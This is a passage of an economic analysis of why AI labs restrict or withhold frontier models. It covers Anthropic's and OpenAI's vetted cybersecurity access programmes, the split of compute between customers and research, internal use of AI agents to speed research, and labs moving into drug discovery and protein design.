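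Selling a limited version alongside the full one raises the developer's income only if the limits matter much more to the customers who pay most. If the limited version were worth $9 million to a security firm, the developer could charge at most $1.7 million for the full one. Its income would fall to $870 million, less than it earned without the limited version.

Fable 5 meets this condition. Its filters remove the abilities that security firms most want and leave most other work untouched. In other respects the theory fits badly:

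- **Price.** Anthropic has charged the same for Mythos as for Fable since June, while the theory has the seller charge more for the full version.
- **Admission.** IBM would sell its faster printer to anyone who paid for it. Anthropic turns away buyers who do not pass its vetting, however much they offer. With no difference in price, security customers would simply choose Mythos, so vetting has to do the sorting that prices do in the theory.
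- **Purpose.** The limits in *Damaged Goods* protect the price of the better version. Anthropic says its limits protect third parties from attacks, in which case they would make sense even if they lost the company money. They also made general release possible, which may be worth more to Anthropic than any premium on Mythos.

The theory better fits Anthropic's extra charge for speed. Any approved customer can choose to run Mythos 5.2 in a fast mode, which Anthropic says costs $16 and $80, twice the normal price. Customers in a hurry therefore pay more for the same model.

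The price cut in June also resembles a publisher's practice of selling an expensive hardback first and a cheap paperback later. But unlike a hardback buyer, who rarely buys the paperback too, an AI customer pays for use and keeps paying after the price falls. A developer that starts with a high price therefore loses few later sales, as long as the price doesn't drive customers to a rival.

### Vetted access as a standing programme

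Anthropic has since replaced the partner list with an application process. Its Cyber Verification Program had already loosened the filters on Opus and Sonnet models for approved security teams. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos, divided the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. Customers on any paid plan can apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

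Approval removes only some of the model's limits, according to Cycode, a security company in the programme. Approved customers can unlock work that serves both attack and defence, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it. Anthropic does not lift its block on uses with little defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware.

For security work, approval can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, while Mythos 5.1, a restricted model released earlier, scored 61.7%. An approved customer using Opus without safeguards could therefore do better than one using Mythos.

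OpenAI runs a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI says it verifies the identity of security workers, after which its models refuse fewer of their requests but still restrict those that could cause real-world harm. In May 2026 most approved teams used GPT-5.5. OpenAI kept a less restricted variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised defenders of critical infrastructure, and worked with firms such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. The Decoder reported that this variant performed about as well as Mythos in tests of cyberattacks.

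OpenAI had criticized Anthropic's approach. On 30 April, it limited an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, and TechCrunch wrote in its headline that OpenAI had done so "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos" (cited in AppSec Santa, 2026).

### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, observed that the invitation-only launch departed from how companies had released proprietary frontier models. Anthropic said it restricted access because attackers could use Mythos Preview to break into important systems before anyone had repaired them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* took this reason seriously, quoting a leaked Anthropic post that warned of models that would exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

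The model's ability to find flaws is well documented. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. In open-source software, the model reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. When Anthropic published an early count, independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. These results make the security reason for restricting access credible, but a company can also have commercial reasons.

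Anthropic's later actions mostly match its stated plan. In April it said it would not release Mythos Preview generally, but would develop safeguards, try them first on a less dangerous Opus model and eventually offer Mythos-class models widely. The timing of the last step is harder to explain. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had "yet to develop" safeguards strong enough for general access, but one week later it launched Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Either the first statement was out of date or Anthropic had changed its mind about how much protection it needed. The reported bypass that led to the government order came to light within three days of the launch.

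#### Scarce computing capacity

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in June. It included Fable 5 in its subscription plans only until 22 June, after which subscribers were to pay for it with usage credits until there was enough capacity to restore it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* also attributed the planned switch to capacity constraints. Anthropic is unlikely to have had more capacity in April, and a model that only 50 organisations can use needs far fewer chips than one released to the public.

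But the June launch also shows that Anthropic could release a model generally while short of chips. It rationed Fable 5 by charging for use and limiting subscribers. It could have done the same in April at $125 per million output tokens, a price that would itself have kept demand down. Scarce capacity may have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting, but it does not explain why the filters single out cybersecurity and biology, since answering a question about either takes no more computing than answering one about tax law.

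#### Premium pricing

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Opus 4.8. Supporting this price is a weak explanation for the restrictions that remain, because Anthropic gave away up to $100 million of use and later charged the same for Mythos and Fable. If it had restricted the model to keep the price high, it would have had reason to limit free use and to keep charging more for Mythos after Fable appeared. The high price may have helped Anthropic recover costs or ration chips during the preview.

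#### Protection from copying

A developer can monitor 200 vetted customers for distillation more easily than it can monitor the public. Fable 5's filters also target distillation, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that the model gives degraded answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. These limits help Anthropic against its competitors, although the company says the distillation filter is meant to stop others from releasing similar abilities without safeguards.

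The choice of partners is some evidence against preventing copying as the main motive. The launch group included Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which sells the rival Gemini models. All three sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so Anthropic had business reasons to include them, and contracts can forbid distillation. Still, a company worried mainly about copying would probably not have given Google the model two months before the public could use a version of it.

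#### Publicity

Restricting a model as too dangerous also advertises how capable it is. Fortune (2026) called the restriction an unusual stance for Anthropic, which was then valued at about $380 billion and preparing to sell shares, but said it could benefit the company in the long run. The credits and the list of famous partners would have helped with publicity whatever Anthropic's reason for the restriction.

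#### What would settle the question

OpenAI restricted the same kind of ability within weeks of its competitor Anthropic, which lends some support to the security explanation. But its decision is not independent evidence, because OpenAI could see how customers and officials had reacted to Anthropic, and the White House was considering rules for such releases.

Several kinds of internal record would be more informative:

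- Data on chip use from April and May would show whether Anthropic could have served more customers. If it had spare capacity, a shortage was not the reason.
- The list of rejected applicants would show whom the vetting kept out. Refusing well-funded firms with weak security would support the security explanation, while refusing secure firms that compete with Anthropic would support a competitive one.
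- The dates on which Anthropic loosened its filters could be compared with improvements in the filters and with the arrival of new chips.
- Pricing documents from before the April launch would show whether anyone had estimated what a restricted model could earn.

On the public evidence, security concerns best explain why Anthropic withheld cyber abilities in particular and still withholds them. A chip shortage may have affected the timing and the high initial price.

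### What approved customers gain over their rivals

Access is valuable partly because competitors lack it. A security company with Mythos can find flaws that its rivals miss, repair its own products sooner and learn to use the model before others can. It can also tell customers that Anthropic chose it, as BeyondTrust did in its announcement *BeyondTrust Selected for Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Help Secure Critical Digital Infrastructure* (KBI.Media). Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

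A developer could in principle charge for this advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five equal security firms each make $100 million a year. If only one firm has the model, it takes $10 million from each of the others, so it makes $140 million and they make $90 million. If every firm but one has it, the excluded firm makes $70 million. If all five have it, their advantages cancel out and each makes $100 million again. A firm would pay up to $50 million for exclusive access, the difference between the $140 million it would make with the model and the $90 million it would make if a rival had it instead. But the developer could earn more by selling to all five. Each would pay up to $30 million to avoid being the only one without the model, or $150 million in total, even though the five firms together make no more than they did before.

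Anthropic publishes prices for tokens and lists no separate fee for access. On those terms, approved firms keep most of any advantage they gain over excluded firms. Anthropic may also benefit because a customer that builds its security work around Claude is more likely to stay.

Smaller organisations are at the greatest disadvantage. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warned against leaving the best security tools to "the few with the cash and the headcount", and welcomed the programme as a way to get those tools to the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In August, Anthropic added a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help these maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

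#### A startup with an unreleased model

Some customers get access to models that no published programme offers. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing open since 2008. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system that the company built and ran with "a non-public Anthropic model". The system completed the proof on the third day of its run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it.

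The conjecture concerns how many times a computer must read its input to answer a yes-or-no question about it. If a quantum computer reads a string of bits *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits of degree at most 2*T*. The proof shows that if such a polynomial varies much, at least one bit has a substantial influence on its value. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits hardly matter. So for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

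Aaronson (2026), one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that specialists had spent years on it and some had built their research programmes around it. Four researchers at Stanford had settled a special case in August. PSI then proved the whole conjecture with a model that other researchers could not buy.

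It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the model. Aaronson does not know what PSI's own system contributed. He assumed that OpenAI had tried the conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from the hundreds of manuscripts OpenAI had posted in October. A strong unreleased model may therefore not have been enough by itself. Running PSI's system with a publicly available model would help separate the system's contribution from the model's. The terms of PSI's access are also unknown. *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that PSI did not name the model and that Anthropic did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

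#### How long the advantage lasts

The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for eight weeks before Anthropic announced the next 150 partners, and for six months before Anthropic let any security team apply for access to Mythos. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had already come close in May, but it was also available only to approved customers.

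Some of the gains from exclusive access last after it ends. A security firm can keep the customers it won while its rivals waited for access, and PSI will remain the first to have proved the conjecture even if Anthropic later sells the same model to the public.

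## Using a withheld model to speed up AI research

A company can use a model it has not released to speed up its own AI research. If the model writes code, runs experiments and catches errors faster than the staff could alone, the company can finish its next model sooner, then sell that model or use it to build another. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a former researcher at a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate, the company could gain more from using the model internally than from selling it.

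A company can use a model for its own research while also selling access to it, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. The two uses compete only for scarce resources, chiefly chips and the engineers who would have to prepare a release. Withholding the model therefore benefits the company only if it frees those resources or prevents rivals from using the model to speed up their own research.

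### How much compute customers should get

Anthropic's chief financial officer spends 30% to 40% of their time managing compute, according to Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*.

A firm with a fixed number of chips gains by moving compute from serving customers to research until the last unit is worth the same in both uses. That point exists because returns usually diminish in both, as a firm serves its best-paying customers and runs its most promising experiments first.

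Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has 100 units of compute and that the value of each use rises with the square root of the compute it gets, so that four times the compute doubles the value. If customers get *x* units and *w* is the weight the firm puts on research, then:

*total value = √x + w√(100 − x)*

The last unit is worth the same in both uses when:

*research compute ÷ customer compute = w²*

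With equal weights, *w* is 1 and customers get 50 units. If the firm doubles the weight on research, *w²* is 4 and customers get only 20. Their compute falls by 60%, but the value of serving them falls by just 37%, because the firm drops the least valuable work first. Total value is only 5% higher than if the firm had kept the split at 50 each, so it can misjudge the split by a fair amount without losing much value.

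In this example, the firm always gives customers some computing power, because the first few units are worth a lot to them. A firm would stop serving customers only if serving them had a fixed cost, such as safety testing, filters or legal work. The table shows how much total value the firm would lose by giving every chip to research.

| Weight on research | Units for customers | Value lost by serving no customers |
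|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 29% |
| 2 | 20 | 11% |
| 5 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5% |

A firm that gives research and sales equal weight would accept fixed costs of up to 29% of total value to keep selling. If it gives research five times the weight of sales, a fixed cost of 3% is too much. Selling can therefore stop being worthwhile because research has become more valuable, even if the cost of release doesn't rise.

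The rule sets how much compute customers get, but not which model they get. A firm could give customers 20 units of compute and use them all to run an older model. Releasing the newest model makes sense if it earns enough extra revenue per chip to cover the cost of preparing it for sale.

### Estimates of the actual split

Downing estimated from Anthropic's filing that less than a third of its compute went to serving customers in the first half of 2026. A leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund, put more than 70% of Anthropic's compute in training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude, according to a passage in AdamYedidia (2026), *Dwarkesh on public model release*. That leaves less than 30% for customers. If Anthropic chose a 70/30 split by the square-root rule, it would be weighting research about 1.5 times as heavily as sales, though a different curve would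 give a different weight.

The letter also estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If internal and customer use need the same compute per unit of use, and customer use takes 30% of total compute, Anthropic's own use takes about 15%, leaving 55% for training and experiments. Staff may well run larger models or harder jobs than customers do, which would make their share higher. These are an outside investor's estimates, and the fund may have had little more information than other outsiders.

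Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose how they allocate compute, and gives a partial breakdown of the company's own use. During the week of 13 to 20 July, about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute went to work driven by AI and about 6% to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The breakdown doesn't include customers' share of compute, but it suggests that AI-driven work still used a modest share of research compute in July.

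When a lab restricts one use of its chips, it can put many of them to other uses. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which the company published in September, tracked the chips used for reinforcement learning. In the week after the restriction, the number running Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number running other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the sample.

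Researchers had other work ready for most of the chips within a week, so restricting a model's use inside a lab does not necessarily free compute for customers. But OpenAI counted the chips and did not measure the value of the work, and the replacement experiments may have been worth much less.

### What AI agents do for researchers

In October, OpenAI's agents finished without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Success varied widely with the kind of work. The agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, or serving, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

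These rates do not translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the result and redo the work if the agent failed. Suppose that a task would take a researcher three hours, that checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that a failed attempt is useless. The researcher then spends on average:

*hours per task = 0.5 + 3 × (1 − success rate)*

| Kind of task | Success rate | Researcher's time saved (illustration) |
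|---|---|---|
| All two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 6% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 29% |
| Checking training runs | 79% | 62% |
| Coding for inference | 25% | 8% |

The success rate doubled between March and October, but the time saved in this example grew nearly fivefold because checking had offset most of the gain in March. If checking took an hour and a half instead, the October agents would save no time.

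OpenAI's staff evidently find the agents worth using. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was consuming more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the figure in the November report was $2,400. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would consume $600,000 of inference in a year of 250 working days.

The $600,000 per median researcher is based on API prices, so it is the revenue OpenAI gives up if customers are waiting for the same chips. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, OpenAI pays only the cost of running them, which would be $120,000 at the 20 cents per dollar of list price assumed earlier for Anthropic. Researchers do not pay the bill themselves, so the spending is only weak evidence of how much the work is worth.

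OpenAI also measured how long its agents run. In mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked less in total than the staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour worked by employees in August. The two ratios cover different groups of staff and may count agents differently, so they do not show that Anthropic is ahead.

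Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026).

None of these figures isolates what withheld models contribute. OpenAI's researchers use Codex, a coding tool that the company also sells, and Anthropic sells Claude Code. The measurements show that labs gain from using AI internally, but the labs would get much of that gain even if every model they used were on sale. Measuring what a withheld model adds would require comparing researchers who had the unreleased model with researchers who had the best model on the market.

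### Why finished tasks are not the same as progress

The 46% success rate describes tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably keep back much of the work they expect agents to fail at. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which could hold the success rate down even as the agents improve. Some successes also depend on people, who intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the six months before the September report.

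Research also has many steps, and speeding up one of them makes the others the limit. Engineers express this as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)*

If writing code takes 30% of the time in a project and AI makes it eight times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.43. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with a much smaller increase in the pace of research. The amount of code may also be a poor measure of the coding work done, since agents may write longer programs or ones that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

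The remaining steps include choosing what to work on. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. Agents have relieved one bottleneck, fixing faults in the company's research systems. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

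People's attention is another limit. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which also takes work. Still, Wilmers and colleagues tracked the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than comparing heavy AI users with other people, because the two groups may differ in other ways. But employees may also adopt a tool just when their work is changing.

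Measures closer to the research are harder to interpret. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown greatly since 2025, and more compute allows more experiments with or without agents. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its figures on code and experiments.

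### From faster research to revenue

Faster research earns nothing until the firm sells a better model or finds another use for it. In the earlier example of a model whose extra profit halves every six months, a three-month delay costs $254 million if rivals catch up in the meantime. If the firm's next model would earn the same profit, the delay would have to bring that model forward by about 2.2 months to make up the loss. Those 2.2 months must be in addition to any time the firm would save by using the first model internally while also selling it.

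The chips freed by the delay are unlikely to achieve this alone. Suppose the release would have cut the compute available for research from 70 units to 60, and that the speed of research rises with the square root of compute. Withholding the model then makes research about 8% faster, which puts the firm one week ahead after three months.

A week's gain may carry over to every later model, but if it is worth $24 million per model (using the same invented figures, without discounting), it would take more than ten models to repay the $254 million. Engineers freed from release work would add some value, but a firm that expects its later models to earn ordinary profits should still usually sell its current model while also using it internally. The calculation changes if a small research lead can grow into a large one.

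### Closing the loop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic uses the term "closing the loop" for a future in which AI agents build and train models themselves, so that Claude could continuously improve Claude. Anthropic says this has not happened and may never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. OpenAI said in September that it had met its target of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

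Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that closing the loop is the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. "Core" is Mowshowitz's judgement, and a prospectus has to warn about many risks. But the plan would help explain why a company with billions in monthly sales uses most of its compute for something other than serving customers.

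Using a model to speed up the development of its successor is commercially appealing because the improvements could compound. For example, three firms might each need 12 months to build their first generation of models. The first firm never gets faster, so five generations take it 60 months. The second adopts a tool that cuts each later generation to 9.6 months, a one-time improvement of 20%, and finishes five generations in about 50 months. The third uses each generation to build the next in 20% less time. It finishes five generations in about 40 months and the next five in about 13 more, while the first firm needs another 60 months for its next five.

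A firm that expects its research gains to compound would give up a lot of revenue for a head start. If a rival's research compounds too, a lead of a few weeks can grow to several model generations, or at least become too large for the rival to close. A firm that expects a single improvement would give up much less. The financial case for withholding models therefore depends heavily on whether the gains compound, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

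### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

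The researchers were more divided on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected public release. The remaining six thought that it would depend on circumstances, such as the company's culture or the government's response. Some participants also expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full model for themselves. Field and colleagues counted how many interviews contained each reason:

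| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A released model would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Compute is limited | Internal use | 10 |
| Release would spread dangerous or valuable abilities | Internal use | 6 |
| Companies need revenue and investors | Release | 10 |
| Governments may intervene | Release | 7 |
| Some companies' business models or cultures favour openness | Release | 6 |
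| Outside customers know uses that the lab does not | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak, or others make the same discovery | Release | 3 |

The interviews are more useful for their arguments than for the proportions. One person could raise several reasons, including ones they found unconvincing, so the counts don't measure agreement. The sample is also small and self-selected, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and a single author devised the categories.

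They also predate the main events of 2026. The release of Fable 5 is somewhat at odds with the expectation of growing secrecy, but employees told Axios about far stronger internal models, which supports it.

### Why the gap might widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), published on 2 December, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that the leading companies will sell less and less of what they have, because the downsides of releasing the best model will grow sharply while the benefits shrink.

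Patel lists the filters, interfaces, legal work and arrangements with cloud companies that a release needs. A model for sale also needs training in skills that AI research does not use, such as making animated videos or slides. All of this takes people and time away from building the next model. As research speeds up, the company gives up more progress for the same few weeks of preparation. In the allocation example, this fixed cost of release would grow while the value of serving customers shrank relative to research.

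Patel also gives a political reason to withhold models. He thinks AI will be able to do some white-collar jobs from start to finish in a year or two, and that each new release could then provoke a strong reaction from the public or the government. A company that used its models only internally might avoid this, but only if outsiders did not notice or mind. That seems doubtful now that companies publish proofs by unreleased models and newspapers report employees' fears about them.

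Patel claims that a company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to today's models. He cites the Situational Awareness letter and concludes that these firms are really self-improvement companies that serve users along the way. He expects that they will eventually stop needing users.

The letter's figures support the first half of this claim better than the second. They show that Anthropic puts most of its compute into research and uses more of its own product than before. But its sales also grew quickly during the same year, and it began selling its strongest class of model in June. A company can increase its internal use without reducing its releases. Patel wants to prevent the gap from growing, and proposes requiring companies to make a model publicly available for 90 days before using it to build a successor.

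### Revenue, feedback and bottlenecks

The most direct reply is that customers pay for the research. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and, by Mowshowitz's count, roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. Tully puts its infrastructure contracts at $630 billion. The $669 billion gap between Mowshowitz's figure and the money on hand equals nearly ten years of sales at the third-quarter 2026 rate, before any other expenses. The commitments are not all due at once, but Anthropic can meet them only through large and growing sales or a great deal of new investment.

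Investors mostly want to see sales too. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "Holding a model back is expensive." The founder said researchers overrate the chance that labs will keep models secret because they think mainly about superintelligence, while labs have to show revenue growth to raise their next $20 billion. In the allocation example, if each dollar earned from customers leads investors to put in another, the weight on customers doubles. This cancels a doubling of the weight on research and returns the split to 50 units each.

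Customers are also paying more for each unit of compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why smarter AI models could drive up compute prices 10x* (2026), an essay that Patel recorded in August, compares lab revenue growing tenfold a year with compute growing threefold, which means revenue per unit of compute more than triples. If a firm starts with equal weights and the value of serving customers triples while the value of research stays the same, the rule gives customers 90 of the 100 units. Patel's two essays thus describe opposing forces. A lab would keep compute in research only if it believed the value of research was rising at least as fast.

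A lab can earn some revenue from older models, so the need for revenue does not by itself force it to release its best one. But older models lose customers quickly, as the OpenRouter data showed. A lab could probably rely on its existing products for a few months, but would do so for longer only if its rivals also withheld their best models or its investors accepted falling sales.

Customers also supply feedback that a lab cannot easily produce for itself. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that labs have "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world because they know so little about fields other than AI. A lawyer or an engineer will notice errors that a machine-learning researcher would miss. This feedback matters most if the lab wants to sell to such people later. A lab that wants its model to be good at AI research needs it less, since its own staff are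 expert users and it can collect some of the other feedback from users of its older models. No lab has published an estimate of how much its customers help improve a model.

Research bottlenecks make compounding gains less likely. Eleven interview participants mentioned limited compute, and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and most expected carrying them out to be easier to automate. Two thought that AI would generate ideas easily and that telling the good ones from the bad would be the hard part. Large experiments can also take months to run, even if an agent writes the code quickly.

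Such a limit may not show at first. Suppose the firm in the example, which builds each generation 20% faster, needs at least six months per generation to run experiments. The first five generations then take 41 months instead of 40, and the next five take 30 months instead of 13. Early progress would look almost the same either way, so investors cannot tell from OpenAI's and Anthropic's current figures which path the companies are on.

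The main bottleneck in research also affects a lab's decision to sell. A lab limited by human judgement gains little research from more chips, so it might as well use them to serve customers. If compute is the limit, agents will speed up research less than their success rates suggest, but each extra chip is worth more to the researchers. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks ease, which would give a lab more reason to take chips from customers, even if its agents turned out to be less useful than it had hoped.

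## Using a withheld model to make other products and discoveries

A lab can use a withheld model to make products other than the next model, such as drugs, programs or finished reports, and sell them without giving customers access to the model. The lab could earn more this way than by selling tokens, because the price of tokens depends little on the value of the work customers do with them.

The drug developer Enveda built a system in which Claude checks manufacturing documents. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* reports that in a test on 1,061 pages, the system cut human review time from more than 25 hours to under three. If a chemist's time is worth $100 an hour (an invented figure), Enveda saved about $2,200. If each page holds 600 tokens and the model writes 50,000 tokens of comments, the job costs about $9 at Fable 5's launch prices.

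On those assumptions, Enveda keeps nearly all of the gain. Anthropic could try to sell finished reviews for $1,000 each, but Enveda would build the same system with tokens from Anthropic or a rival. A lab can set its price by the value of the result only if its rivals have nothing comparable and it does not sell cheap access to the same capability.

### Who profits from an invention

Inventors often earn little from their inventions while imitators, customers and suppliers profit. *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains this by how easily others can copy the invention and who owns the complementary assets. These are the other things needed to earn income from an invention, such as laboratories, licences, data and sales channels. If copying is easy and complementary assets are scarce, their owners take most of the profit. If many suppliers offer them, the inventor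 can obtain those assets cheaply and keep more of the profit.

Withholding a model makes its abilities harder to copy, but the lab still needs the complementary assets. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a later article by Teece, treats getting them as a choice between building them and paying another firm for access.

*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) classes AI as an enabling technology, one that many industries use to develop their own products. The pioneers of such technologies typically capture "only a tiny fraction of the value". Patents rarely protect inventions well, except on new drugs. A lab is therefore much better placed to profit from a drug discovery if it owns the patent than if it sells tokens to the drugmaker, provided it can get the drug to market.

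A hypothetical drug candidate shows how much the complementary assets matter. Suppose it has a 10% chance of approval in ten years and would be worth $5 billion if approved. Discounted at 10% a year, it is worth $193 million today before development costs. If laboratory work and trials would cost an AI lab $150 million in today's money, the lab can expect to make $43 million by developing the drug alone. A drugmaker with its own trial staff might spend only $100 million and expect to make $93 million. The lab would then make more by giving the drugmaker the candidate in return for anything over 46% of the profit.

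Owning the assets makes more sense for a lab with many candidates. If the lab could cut its costs to the drugmaker's level by spending $400 million on facilities and staff, it would need eight such candidates to recover the money.

### Drug discovery

Anthropic has begun to acquire some of these assets. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* reported the purchase of a startup that applies AI to drug discovery, citing one person with knowledge of the deal. TechCrunch confirmed the deal through its own sources, according to Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal*. Anthropic had not confirmed it when pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m* described Coefficient as a company of nine people. Several outlets reported the purchase, but the price comes from unnamed sources.

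Anthropic paid $400 million for Coefficient, or about $44 million per employee. It paid in shares, and *Anthropic buoys biotech ambitions with 400 million acquisition* puts the dilution of existing shareholders at 0.1%, with Anthropic then valued at $380 billion. A lab with a very high valuation can buy complementary assets for a tiny share of its equity. But Coefficient's team joined a group that develops tools for the biotech industry, so Anthropic may have bought the company as much to improve what it sells to drugmakers as to make its own drugs.

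Other steps point more clearly towards making drugs. Anthropic's head of life sciences confirmed that the company has built a laboratory for physical experiments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Anthropic says in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it has started its own drug programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy.

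Anthropic acquired the muscular dystrophy work when it bought Mithril Medicine, which its founder, Cody Tranbarger, ran alone. Tranbarger used Claude to coordinate contracts and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from concept to mouse experiments in under 18 months, with positive early results. This is an encouraging sign for AI in drug development but a weak argument for withholding models, because Tranbarger did the work as an outsider, before the acquisition, and without owning a laboratory.

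#### OpenAI's protein designs

OpenAI has published more direct evidence about an unreleased model. In November 2026 it announced that its GPT-6 models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. A protein that binds to a chosen target in the body can be the starting point for a drug. The protein company Onava tested some of the designs in the laboratory, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the results:

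| Task | Type of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | Laboratory | 35 of 322 bound (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | Laboratory | 128 of 182 bound (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | Laboratory | 179 of 272 still bound (66%) |
| Proteins built around a required feature (MotifBench) | Computer only | 43.7% met both criteria |

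GPT-6.2, which is on sale, designed the small proteins in the first row. Specialised models supplied their chemical sequences and chose which ones to test, so GPT-6.2 did not achieve the 10.9% success rate alone. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%. At those rates, a laboratory would have to test about nine of OpenAI's designs to find one that binds, or about five of RFdiffusion's. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

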